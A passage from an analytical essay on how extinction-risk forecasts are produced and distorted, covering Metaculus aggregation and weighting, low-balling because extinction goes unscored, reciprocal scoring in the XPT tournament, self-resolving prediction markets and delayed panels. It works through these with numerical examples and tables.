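The mean starts higher because a few very high forecasts pull it up. With forecasts capped at 100%, it is 8.4% for the honest crowd and 5.9% after the switch. The table also includes the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the forecasts, and the results if people enter 90% instead of 0.1%.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3.0% | 8.4% | 3.0% |
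| 10% of people enter 0.1% | 2.4% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| 30% of people enter 0.1% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% of people enter 90% | 3.7% | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| 30% of people enter 90% | 7.0% | 32.8% | 8.3% |

When 30% of people switch to practically zero, the mean falls by 30% and the median by 57%. If instead one person in ten enters 90%, the mean doubles, while the median rises by less than a quarter. Using the median therefore limits the effect of a few alarmists, but not of a large minority who bet low. The median doesn't depend on how low that minority goes. If they could enter one in a million, the median would still be 1.3%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.14%.

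*Metaculus and medians* quotes a complaint that one vote per person gives somebody who is making things up as much weight as an expert. The usual defence is that joke entries have little effect on a median. On an extinction question, however, the joke entries are all at the bottom of the range, and there may be enough of them to lower the median.

Real crowds disagree more than this imaginary one. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, the middle 90% of non-zero forecasts ran from a yearly extinction risk of about one in eight million to 0.86%, according to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*. That is a standard deviation of more than 3 on the log scale. With a standard deviation of exactly 3, the same 30% of low entries would pull the median from 3% to 0.55%. The choice of aggregate matters even more. Over the 78 years to 2100, the XPT's median yearly risk adds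 up to 2.2%, its geometric mean to 1.1% and its mean to 12%.

A gap between the median and mean forecast is a sign of disagreement, but we can't tell from it whether anyone is gaming the score. In October 2024, Metaculus' question about extinction five years after AGI had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. Nine of the 70 forecasters at 99% and the other 61 averaging about 0.5% would produce that mean. The invented crowd, with 30% of people at 0.1% and another 10% at 90%, would have a similar median of 1.6% and mean of 14%. An honest crowd with a median of 1% and a log spread of about 3.1 would also look similar, and nearly a quarter of its members would sincerely believe 0.1% or less. Metaculus' question about whether a climate disaster would kill 95% of people also has a gap, with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 6.6%.

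The probability on the post-AGI question has continued to change as more people have forecast on it. Metaculus showed 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters, and was back at 1% in a 2026 listing, with 168.

### A number set by the latest arrivals

The example so far has weighted all entries equally, but Metaculus gives recent ones more weight. Under its e^√n rule, the newest of 1,800 entries counts about 250,000 times as much as the middle one, and the newest 57 or so together carry half the total weight.

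Reproducing the 30% in the example would therefore take far fewer than 540 people. Thirty forecasting in a row, perhaps after reading the same joke, would be enough. Their influence would halve once another sixty people had forecast.

This may help to explain why the published figure moves so much for a question about the rest of the century. It was 0.3% when Dickens checked in mid-July 2025, 0.5% when a commenter called skmmcj checked twelve days later, and 1% by October. The number of forecasters had grown from 1,285 in January to about 1,800 in October, so there were many new people who could move the figure. Nobody seems to have established why they moved it up.

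Approaching deadlines and bad scores push people to revise their forecasts on ordinary questions, but nothing does this on an extinction question, so a forecast can stay unchanged for years. Metaculus partly remedies this by having old forecasts expire, and it emails forecasters beforehand so that they can reaffirm, according to its *FAQ*. But under the default setting, a forecast made on the 2100 question the week it opened, in November 2017, would have lasted until early 2026, so the default would not yet have removed any forecasts from this question when Metaculus announced changes to automatic withdrawal in June 2025.

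Stale forecasts matter mainly on questions that attract few new forecasters. When new forecasters keep arriving, the weighting gives older forecasts little influence. With 44 forecasters, the newest seven or eight forecasts carry half the weight, and if nobody else joins, they keep it whatever happens in the world. The Ragnarök series includes several questions of this size. The question of whether a catastrophe from some "other risk" would kill at least 95% of people had only 30 forecasters on Metaculus and a community prediction of 23.9%.

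### Weights earned on shorter questions

Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus gave more weight to forecasters with better records and then "extremised" the result, pushing it away from 50% to correct for common human biases.

On questions that resolved, the Metaculus Prediction scored only slightly better than the community prediction. For 2021, the site reports Brier scores of 0.107 and 0.108, respectively. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 and 0.127 over all questions.

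An adjustment that slightly improves forecasts on ordinary questions can change small probabilities by a large proportion. Suppose a site extremises forecasts by raising the odds to the power 1.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. A forecast of 30% becomes 27%, a change few readers would notice, but a forecast of 3% is halved to 1.5%. Extinction questions can't be used to check whether that halving made the forecast more accurate.

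The weights have the same weakness, since forecasters earn them on questions that resolve fairly soon. The forecasting writer niplav studied two sets of about 45,000 forecasts each, made between one day and ten years before resolution. Overall, earlier forecasts were less accurate, although the results differed between the two sets. Even the longest-range forecasts covered only about a seventh of the time left until 2100.

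Giving more weight to forecasters with good records might also favor the wrong people, because someone skilled at collecting points is well placed to notice that they would lose none if extinction happened. If the 30% who enter 0.1% in the example each had twice the weight of an honest forecaster, the median would fall to 0.33% instead of 1.3%. There is no evidence that skilled forecasters enter low probabilities more often than others, and some of the best give estimates that aren't low. A commenter on the XPT announcement noticed that several of the strongest performers in a 2023 forecasting contest had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that their own estimates were also higher.

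A reader commenting on Tamay's tables noted that the community prediction for a fall of at least 10% in the world's population was about 24%, while the weighted forecasts for the separate causes added up to about 14%. Someone who worked with Metaculus confirmed that the weighted forecast for the overall question lay between those two figures. Billions of people would survive such a catastrophe, so a missing score isn't the obvious cause of the gap. Extremising alone would push the weighted forecast lower.

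Dickens reports an even larger gap, but he seems to have mislabeled two numbers from the same aggregate. He says that the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of losing 95% of the population according to the community prediction, and 3.66% according to the Metaculus Prediction. The two figures probably describe different events. Tamay's September 2023 table lists weighted forecasts for six kinds of catastrophe with a probability above zero. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one *10%* population loss is exactly 12.16%. The near-extinction column, which requires a 95% loss, adds up to exactly 3.66%.

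### Which figures really contradict each other

People who compare extinction forecasts keep finding pairs that seem inconsistent, some only because the forecasts answer different questions.

In the summer of 2020, the forum user who asked how to interpret the Ragnarök series noticed a 1% chance that more than 95% of humans would be killed by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction by the same date. Both figures could be right only if at least half of the extinction risk came from routes outside Tamay's definition of near extinction, which requires the population to fall by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25. Humanity could dwindle slowly, for example, or everyone could become software, which counts as extinction under the 2100 question. Few forecasters can have believed that such routes made up half of the risk, so the figures contradict each other in practice. One cause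 may have been the 1% minimum that Metaculus then imposed. The minimum applied to direct answers about extinction, but the Ragnarök figure was the product of several answers and so could be below 1%.

The forecasts compared in 2025, from the 2100 question and the Ragnarök series, are compatible despite appearing to contradict each other. Replying to Dickens, skmmcj multiplied two community predictions, a 35% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, to get 3.5%. The 2100 question stood at 0.5%. The two figures agree if about one near extinction in seven goes on to kill everybody. Metaculus users put the chance of extinction after such a collapse at 22%, which implies a 0.8% chance of extinction overall, close to the 1% that the site displayed in October. This agreement shouldn't carry much weight, because the 35% estimate is very uncertain.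 In August 2025, the displayed range for Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) ran from 10% to 60%.

The forecasts within the series are less consistent with each other. In December 2024, the Metaculus forecast gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people. If only 10% of all catastrophes are that deadly, AI can cause no more than 22% of all catastrophes, but Tamay's 2023 table gives it nearly half. These numbers come from different years and aggregates, but it would take a large change of opinion to reconcile them.

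A clearer contradiction appeared in October 2025, when the forecast chance of extinction before 2100 was 1% on the 17th and the forecast chance of extinction within five years of AGI was 2% on the 28th. In the 2026 listing, the first general AI system has at least a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. If that is about right, extinction within five years of AGI contributes at least 1.5%, which is more than the 1% for all causes before 2100. Rounding probably isn't the explanation, because Metaculus displays decimals on other questions. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, since the 142 people who answered one question and the 1,800 who answered the other were mostly different people. The conflict disappeared when the post-AGI figure returned to 1%.

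The mean of a set of forecasts can conflict with a related forecast even when the median doesn't. In October 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) was a 3.0% chance of a population below five billion. That is compatible with the 1.0% median for extinction at the same point, but not with the 13.2% mean. Only 28 people had answered the population question, compared with 70 for the extinction question, so the people with very high extinction forecasts may have skipped it.

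A trader on jack's Manifold market complained, apparently in 2023, that Metaculus had a second question with the same extinction criteria plus an added condition, and that its probability was higher. A conditional probability is normally higher if the condition makes extinction more likely. The higher figure is inconsistent only if, multiplied by the chance of the condition, it exceeds the unconditional probability. The trader quoted 1.4% for the unconditional question, so if the condition had a 50% chance of being met, the other question could have been as high as 2.8% without inconsistency.

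Tamay's figure for near extinction caused by AI rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. This rise is a change of opinion, and it may be one of the more trustworthy results in the tables because the score was missing on both dates. In the example, if the honest median doubled from 3% to 6% while 30% of people kept entering 0.1%, the published median would also double, from 1.3% to 2.6%. A constant share of low bettors lowers the published median but doesn't change its trend, provided that similar people answer each time.

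The tables also show a hard-to-believe drop in the probability that climate change or geoengineering would kill a tenth of humanity, from 0.51% to 0.00% over the same fifteen months. That is at least a hundredfold decrease. Betting low is a poor explanation, because such a disaster would leave plenty of people to award scores. Giving a few forecasters heavy weight and then extremising the result could have caused the drop.

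### How much comes from the missing score?

In January 2025, Metaculus displayed a range of 0.1% to 8% around the 2100 question's median. If that range covers the middle half of forecasts, as it does on Metaculus' date questions, at least a quarter of the weighted entries were at the site's minimum of 0.1%.

If exactly a quarter of entries were at the 0.1% minimum and, as an extreme assumption, all of them were insincere, removing them would move the median to what is now the 62nd or 63rd percentile. That percentile is between 1% and 8%, and fitting a log-normal curve through the known points gives an estimate of 2.7%. If 35% of entries were at the minimum, the same method gives about 4%. The joke strategy could therefore have lowered this figure by a factor of three or four at most, unless many people also understate their forecasts without going as low as 0.1%. The true effect is presumably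 smaller, because some of the forecasts at the minimum are certainly sincere.

Estimates of extinction risk vary just as widely among people whose forecasts are not scored. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the question before the event. The study attributes the difference mainly to who chose to attend, along with changes in the wording and answer format and more than two years of progress in AI.

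The researchers' 5% is five times the Metaculus figure, but that ratio doesn't measure the distortion, because the researchers' question had no deadline and included disempowerment that leaves people alive. Their answers weren't very consistent either. Dickens points out that the median was higher, at 10%, for a narrower version of the question that was limited to disasters caused by humans losing control of AI. Contradictions like those on Metaculus can evidently arise without any scoring rule.

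The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages. A commenter below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that the estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude, far more than a factor of three or four. A drop that large would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

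It is unclear whether the change in format or the change in examples lowered the answers. The commenter attributed the difference to the format, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99 and encounter odds in connection with lotteries. Another commenter thought the examples mattered more and proposed swapping them, so that people asked for percentages would first read about lightning deaths and people asked for odds would first read about coins and dice. If the people asked for percentages then gave the lower answers, the examples would be responsible.

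Some respondents may also have misunderstood the numbers. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports that almost 30% of German and US participants in one study couldn't say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers can mistake a bigger denominator for a bigger risk, so a few respondents may have written an enormous number to express alarm. Confusion on that scale probably couldn't shift a median a millionfold by itself. Percentages below 1% also have problems, and the same work suggests that "so many in every 10,000 people" may be clearer.

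An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament. Most experts there already had considered views, and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If experts' estimates fell by four orders of magnitude and superforecasters' by three, the employee would be right, but the published risks would still be far too high or far too low, depending on which format is trusted.

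Metaculus asks for percentages, which pushes forecasts up, and its minimum forces extreme sceptics to answer higher still. The missing score pushes forecasts down, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel. Multiplying the 1% by three to correct for low betting corrects only for the missing score. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the suspicion that missing rewards also affected the XPT's superforecasters, though the tournament had its own ways of rewarding people.

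### Where the numbers go

Tamay Besiroglu was already publishing the results in his *Ragnarök series* (2019), with a tool for charting them. His later forum tables are short and go to two decimal places, which makes them easy to copy. One reader replied with a database of all the existential-risk estimates they knew of, which included a link to the Metaculus forecasts. Another recommended a tool that searches several forecasting sites at once and linked to its first 120 results for "existential risk".

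Copies go out of date, and sometimes the original does too. The text above the September 2023 table still gives a total near-extinction risk of about 1.9%, which is the sum of the June 2022 figures. The newer figures add up to 3.66%, so a reader who quotes the text reports about half the table's total.

Economists have used such forecasts as inputs. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the XPT's extinction forecasts and separates the biological risks from the rest with the formula

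non-biological risk = 1 − (1 − total risk) / (1 − biological risk).

With a total of 1% and a biological risk of 0.01%, the result is 0.99%. The paper uses this figure to discount forecasts of pandemics for the chance that humanity first goes extinct from another cause or AI transforms the world. It concedes that the derived figures probably don't match what the superforecasters actually believe, but treats them as good enough for this purpose. That seems reasonable. If the forecasters who reported a total of 1% really believed 2%, the chance of avoiding extinction from other causes would fall only from 99% to 98%, and the discount would barely change. The same error would matter much more to a government deciding how much to spend on *preventing* extinction. The value of prevention is proportional to the risk, so the error would halve the government's budget.

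Campaigners use the figures more loosely. The commenter who raised the odds result had often seen people cite a median expert's estimate of 2% as a reason to take the danger from AI seriously. The commenter wondered whether people would be citing "1 in 50,000" if the question had been asked in another format.

One defence of Metaculus is that it at least makes its errors in public. Linch took this seriously but did not find it overwhelming, and the record partly supports it. Because Metaculus publishes each step, skmmcj could show that 0.5% and 3.5% were compatible, and readers can use simple arithmetic to trace Dickens's 12.16% to its probable source. Nobody can do that with an official's private hunch that extinction is "very unlikely". But the errors stay visible only while the figure keeps a label that readers can check, such as "Median 1%, about 1,800 forecasters, biological humans only,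 October 2025". Once someone copies it into a spreadsheet as "1%", its errors are as hard to see as those in the official's hunch.

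## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

An organiser can score a forecast next week, without waiting until 2100, by comparing it with other people's forecasts. Humanity will almost certainly still exist next week, so the forecaster can expect a score and her reward whether she thinks the long-run risk is 0.1% or 50%. But she earns the reward by matching other people's forecasts, which could all be wrong.

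### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method for questions that nobody can resolve soon, or at all:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. The members of each group research the question, discuss it among themselves and enter their forecasts.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each group.
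4. Each member receives more money the closer her forecast is to the median of the other group.

Suppose the organiser subtracts the squared distance between her forecast *f* and the other group's median *m*. She doesn't know *m* in advance, so she expects to lose

E[(f − m)²] = (f − E[m])² + Var(m).

Only the first term depends on *f*, and it is smallest when *f* equals E[m], her expected value for the median. If she thinks the other group's median is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, her best report is 4%. This is true whether her own probability is 0.1%, 4% or 40%.

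When a forecaster is scored on how well she predicts another group's median forecast, her own belief matters only as a clue to what that group will say. Karger and colleagues think it is a good clue, because if the group consists of careful people with access to the same information, her best guess about the truth should also be her best guess about their median forecast.

They illustrate what could go wrong with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can enter 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. They can win with any of the three numbers, and once everyone expects a particular one, nobody gains by switching. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that everyone who does it gets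 500 million, then 500 million is the only answer that can win.

Forecasts of extinction varied widely in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), so forecasters who put in the effort probably don't all arrive at the same probability.

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which people might depart from honest forecasting, and suggest remedies:

- A forecaster may expect the other group to be biased and adjust her answer to match. The remedy is to recruit people with a record of good calibration.
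- She may know something that the other group doesn't, such as an article in a little-read language, and leave it out. Large teams help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
- She may do very little work. Organisers can require visible contributions to the discussion and give prizes for good written reasoning.
- She may have a friend in the other group and agree on an answer. Organisers can keep the teams anonymous or add more teams.

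The first two remedies are weaker on extinction questions. A good record on elections and oil prices is little evidence that a group is unbiased about human extinction. And while someone merely has to find an article, they can find an unusual argument about extinction and still reject it. A forecaster who is convinced by such an argument has to guess how many people in the other group would also be convinced, and she should mostly ignore it if she expects them to reject it.

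Lehmann gives the simpler example of a game in which two strangers earn points by typing the same label for a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species. Lehmann thinks scoring forecasters against the median of a whole group gives them more reason to reveal what they know, because a group's median is often more accurate than any one member's forecast.

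### Two tests of the method

Karger and colleagues first tested the idea on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021, they recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and asked them for ten forecasts about June 30. The topics included COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, participants gave the five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The researchers excluded people who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants.

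The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the Brier condition, the five most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. In the reciprocal condition, the prizes would go to the five people who came closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control condition, the researchers would draw the winners at random. The table shows the median error in each condition, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

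| | Control | Brier | Reciprocal | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 433 | 423 | 428 | 17 |
| Error of the middle value | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| Error of all five values | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| Median minutes spent | 37 | 41 | 44 | 135 |

On the middle value, the researchers' main measure, the reciprocal group did better than the control group (p = 0.001) and about as well as the Brier group (p = 0.40). On all five values together, it did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

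A p-value of 0.40 doesn't establish that the two methods are equally good. If we compare averages instead of medians, the reciprocal group was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the Brier group on the main measure, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 better to 0.19 worse. The Brier group's whole advantage over the control group was 0.18 standard deviations.

The difference on all five values may mean less than it seems to. The researchers measured the squared distance between each value and the outcome, so a forecaster could improve her expected result by entering her mean estimate for all five. This measure favours people who give narrow ranges, even if they are less certain than those ranges imply. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two. For New York cases, the Brier group's range was 122 to 348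 and the reciprocal group's was 122 to 413.

Lehmann's main objection is that the trial's participants were predicting superforecasters, whom the researchers scored against the actual outcomes, so the trial didn't test two groups predicting each other. For a participant who assumes that superforecasters know much more than she does, trying to match them is almost the same task as trying to be right. The instructions also told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. On an extinction question, no panel of forecasters can be scored against the outcome in the same way.

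The second study used two teams that did predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had about two dozen experienced forecasters estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change those numbers. The teams worked separately for two weeks, and each person's bonus depended on how close they came to the other team's median.

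The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected the largest benefit from a mask mandate combined with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, with a median estimate of 48,000 lives saved that year. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save no lives in 2020.

Nobody can observe what those policies would have done, but the forecasts of total deaths did resolve, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the forecast was about 110,000, but the US had already reported almost 317,000 by September 29. The forecasters had typically given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year.

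So the teams' agreement about policies is evidence that another similar team would have given similar answers, but only weak evidence that the answers were right, because people who read the same epidemiological models can make the same mistakes.

After the tournament, 19 of the participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated the difference at 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it might be inaccurate. Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three had thought they might have information that it lacked.

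A 15% difference would hardly matter in a forecast of extinction, where it would turn 1% into 0.85%. But the survey shows that more than a third of these experienced forecasters understood the incentive to forecast something other than what they believed and acted on it, even on a subject where they had plenty of data.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts revised their forecasts in teams and wrote detailed explanations. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations, hoping participants would persuade one another.

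The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The superforecasters put the risk by 2030 at one in a million. They thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but that AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Nearly three months of debate did little to close the eightfold gap between the two groups. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion had produced most of its benefits within a couple of weeks. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15, so people had little time for the main sources of disagreement. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was another round of hype.

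McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement was over how powerful AI would become this century. A separate survey gives his explanation some support. In that survey, the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that very advanced AI would exist by 2070. The higher figure was still only a third of the experts' estimate without that assumption.

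The participants also differed in effort. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another remembered someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

It is unclear how much reciprocal scoring influenced the results. If everyone had entered the number they expected everyone else to enter, the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts would probably have been closer together. The gap suggests that many people reported what they believed, or at least what they expected people like themselves to say.

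The Institute also looked separately at the fifth of participants with the best reciprocal scores. The superforecasters in this group gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The experts in this group also gave lower estimates than other experts, often by a factor of ten. The Institute reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-range questions, so perhaps we should trust these lower estimates more.

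Forecasters who accurately predict other people's forecasts probably don't deserve much more trust about existential catastrophe. People tend to think that others share their opinions (the false-consensus effect), so someone with a typical opinion has an advantage in predicting the group. In a tournament where most people think extinction is very unlikely, those who agree will find it easier to predict the median, whether or not they are right.

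The briefing material may also have influenced the forecasts. For the question about AI, participants received a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. An honest forecaster might anchor on that number, and a forecaster who wanted to match strangers' forecasts could choose it because she knew they had all seen it.

The XPT's superforecasters put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, the same figure Metaculus displayed in late 2025. If missing scores had greatly lowered the Metaculus forecast, and reciprocal scoring had fixed this in the XPT, we might expect the XPT figure to be higher. But different people made the two forecasts at different times, and the superforecasters could have been matching a low number they expected from one another.

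### When everyone expects everyone else to report low

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Critics of reciprocal scoring can similarly object that it rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts instead of giving their own judgment, and this objection is especially serious for forecasts of extinction.

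Suppose every member of both groups privately believes the risk is 5%. They have all heard that people bet low on extinction questions, so each expects the other group's median to be 1%. Everyone enters 1%, both medians are 1%, and everyone gets a perfect score. The rumour alone is enough to cause this, even if nobody is joking or hoping to collect points in 2100. The published result will then seem to confirm the rumour to anyone who enters the next tournament.

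Reciprocal scoring produces honest answers only if each group expects the other to answer honestly. If each group instead expected the other to exaggerate the risk to raise the alarm, both would score better by exaggerating too, which would confirm the expectation.

Karger and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that forecasters also care about the truth. In their model, a forecaster loses α(f − θ)² for being wrong about the true value θ, and π(f − c)² for missing the other forecasters' average *c*. If she believes *p*, her best report is the weighted average

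f = (αp + πc) / (α + π).

The next table applies this to someone who believes 5% and expects the others to report 1%.

| Weight on matching relative to truth (π/α) | Her best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1.04% |

If everyone knows the others believe 5% and care about the truth, reports of 1% shouldn't last. With a ratio of 10, she would realise that the others will report 1.4% rather than 1%, so she should report 1.7%. They will realise this too, and so on, until everyone is back at 5%. But each step closes only an eleventh of the remaining gap. It takes eight steps to get past 3%, and few people reason that far about strangers. The argument also fails if she thinks the others sincerely believe 1%, because she then has no reason to expect them to move.

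The size of the prize is difficult to choose. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to get people to work hard, but a large prize also increases π, which gives forecasters more reason to follow a rumour.

Another reply to Keynes is that the truth is an obvious answer for people to coordinate on when they can't communicate. If two strangers have to give the same temperature for Sydney on June 30, they will probably both look up the weather records. There are no such records for extinction, but the strangers can easily find a few famous estimates.

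An experiment could measure how much this matters. The organisers would give half of the participants a briefing featuring an earlier estimate of 1%, give the other half a briefing featuring 10%, and tell everyone that the other team had read the same briefing as they had. Within each half, they would score some people reciprocally and pay the rest a flat fee. If the briefing shifted the forecasts of the reciprocally scored people more, they would be using it to match one another.

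There is some evidence that people coordinate when they can. Gao and colleagues (2014), whose work Lehmann reviews, paid people to report a private signal and rewarded them according to how their reports compared with other players' reports. Over many rounds, players learned to give untruthful answers that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more honest. The game was easy to exploit because it had only two possible answers and displayed the payoffs. Honesty also took no effort in the game, whereas an honest forecast of extinction takes research.

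### A market that ends without an answer

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasters with people who have seen roughly the same evidence. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that compares forecasters with someone who has seen more evidence than they have.

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each can see all the earlier forecasts, and she enters a new probability that takes account of them and of whatever she knows herself. After every entry, the organiser uses a random draw with a small, fixed chance of ending the market, so nobody can tell who will be last. The organiser then treats the final forecast as though it were the answer. If the previous forecast was q₀, hers is *q* and the final one is *r*, she receives

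r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast from 5% to 10%. She gains 0.036 units if the final forecast is 12%, loses 0.032 if it is 3%, and breaks even if it is 7.2%. As with reciprocal scoring, she does best by entering the final forecast she expects on average.

A forecaster could exaggerate what she knows, and the final forecaster might read her entry and believe it. That would pull the final forecast in her direction and earn her more for having predicted a large move. The last *k* forecasters therefore get a flat fee instead of a score. Each scored forecaster is then at least *k* places from the end, and the information that arrives in between outweighs her influence on the final forecast.

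How large *k* must be depends on how much each person knows. In a simple case, each forecaster has one private clue, which points in the right direction with probability *a*. From a bound that Srinivasan and colleagues derive, the final forecast she expects can differ from her own honest probability by at most

¼ × [a/(1 − a) − (1 − a)/a] × [2√(a(1 − a))]ᵏ.

| Chance that a clue is right | *k* for a difference of at most 1 percentage point | *k* for at most 0.1 points |
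|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45 | 71 |
| 60% | 149 | 262 |
| 55% | 461 | 919 |

The last column applies to a risk of around 1%. Clues about extinction are presumably weak, so the organiser might have to pay several hundred people a flat fee. If *k* is 262 and markets average 362 forecasts, each forecaster would have a 52% chance of getting the flat fee. These values of *k* are large enough to guarantee the result, but smaller ones may work in practice.

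The guarantee also requires forecasters to be rational and indifferent to risk, and to know this about one another. They must start from a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. Different clues must lead to different probabilities, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew. The clues must also be independent given the true answer, and each must carry a minimum amount of information.

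The assumption of a common prior is hard to reconcile with the XPT results. In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if rational people share a prior and their probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The superforecasters and experts in the XPT discussed their forecasts for months and still differed by a factor of eight. It seems more likely that they started from different views about how the world works than that some of them were irrational or didn't listen.

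If forecasters enter what they believe whatever the earlier forecasts were, the final forecast depends on who comes last. Suppose 70% of them believe 0.4% and the rest believe 3%. The average final forecast is then 1.2%. Anyone who notices this should enter 1.2%, whichever group she belongs to, and the market would then settle on a compromise that none of them believes.

It is also doubtful that the forecasts are independent. The XPT's participants had read the same handful of estimates, and some reused philosopher Joe Carlsmith's calculation with their own numbers. If an essay justifies doubling the odds of extinction, it should raise a forecast of 1% to about 2%. But if ten people who have read it forecast in turn, and each treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence, they double the odds ten times and reach about 91%.

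The market has one advantage over reciprocal scoring. If all the forecasters enter the same number without thinking, they all get the top score under reciprocal scoring but zero in the market, which scores each forecaster on her improvement over the previous forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore consider this outcome less plausible than honest reporting. It could still persist, because zero is better than a loss. If the forecast is 0.1% and a forecaster expects it to finish there, she would expect to lose 0.046 units by raising it to the 5% she believes.

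Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests of their design, and the evidence from similar markets is mixed. In a trial by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), people traded on the share of black balls in an urn. A market that paid out at its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid out on the truth. But many participants failed a comprehension test, so they may not have known which kind of market they were in. Slamka and colleagues (2012) found that markets that paid out on their own prices did slightly worse than an ordinary one. Their study had only 78 participants, whose forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance.

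### What a chain of forecasts leaves out

The organiser could also wait several years before comparing forecasts. A forecaster who today predicts the risk of extinction by 2100 would receive her score in 2031, when a new panel answers the same question with five more years of evidence. The 2031 panel would be scored against a panel in 2036, and so on. This would reward forecasters for anticipating what later panels will believe.

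The following objection is original. The panel in 2031 will exist only if humanity does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, including a 2% chance in the first five years. If humanity reaches 2031, the remaining risk is

(0.10 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 8.2%.

The forecaster will be alive to receive a score only if the panel meets in 2031, and an honest panel will then say 8.2%. She therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 8.2% today, which leaves out the 2% chance that extinction happens before the panel meets.

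The omission grows with the delay. For the next table, suppose also that 6 of the 10 percentage points fall in the first 25 years.

| When the honest panel meets | Risk before then | Her best report today |
|---|---|---|
| In one month | 0.03% | 9.97% |
| In five years | 2% | 8.2% |
| In 25 years | 6% | 4.3% |
| At the end of 2100 | 10% | 0% |

Someone who expects the danger to come soon loses the most. If 8 of her 10 percentage points of risk fell in the first five years, her best report would be only 2.2%.

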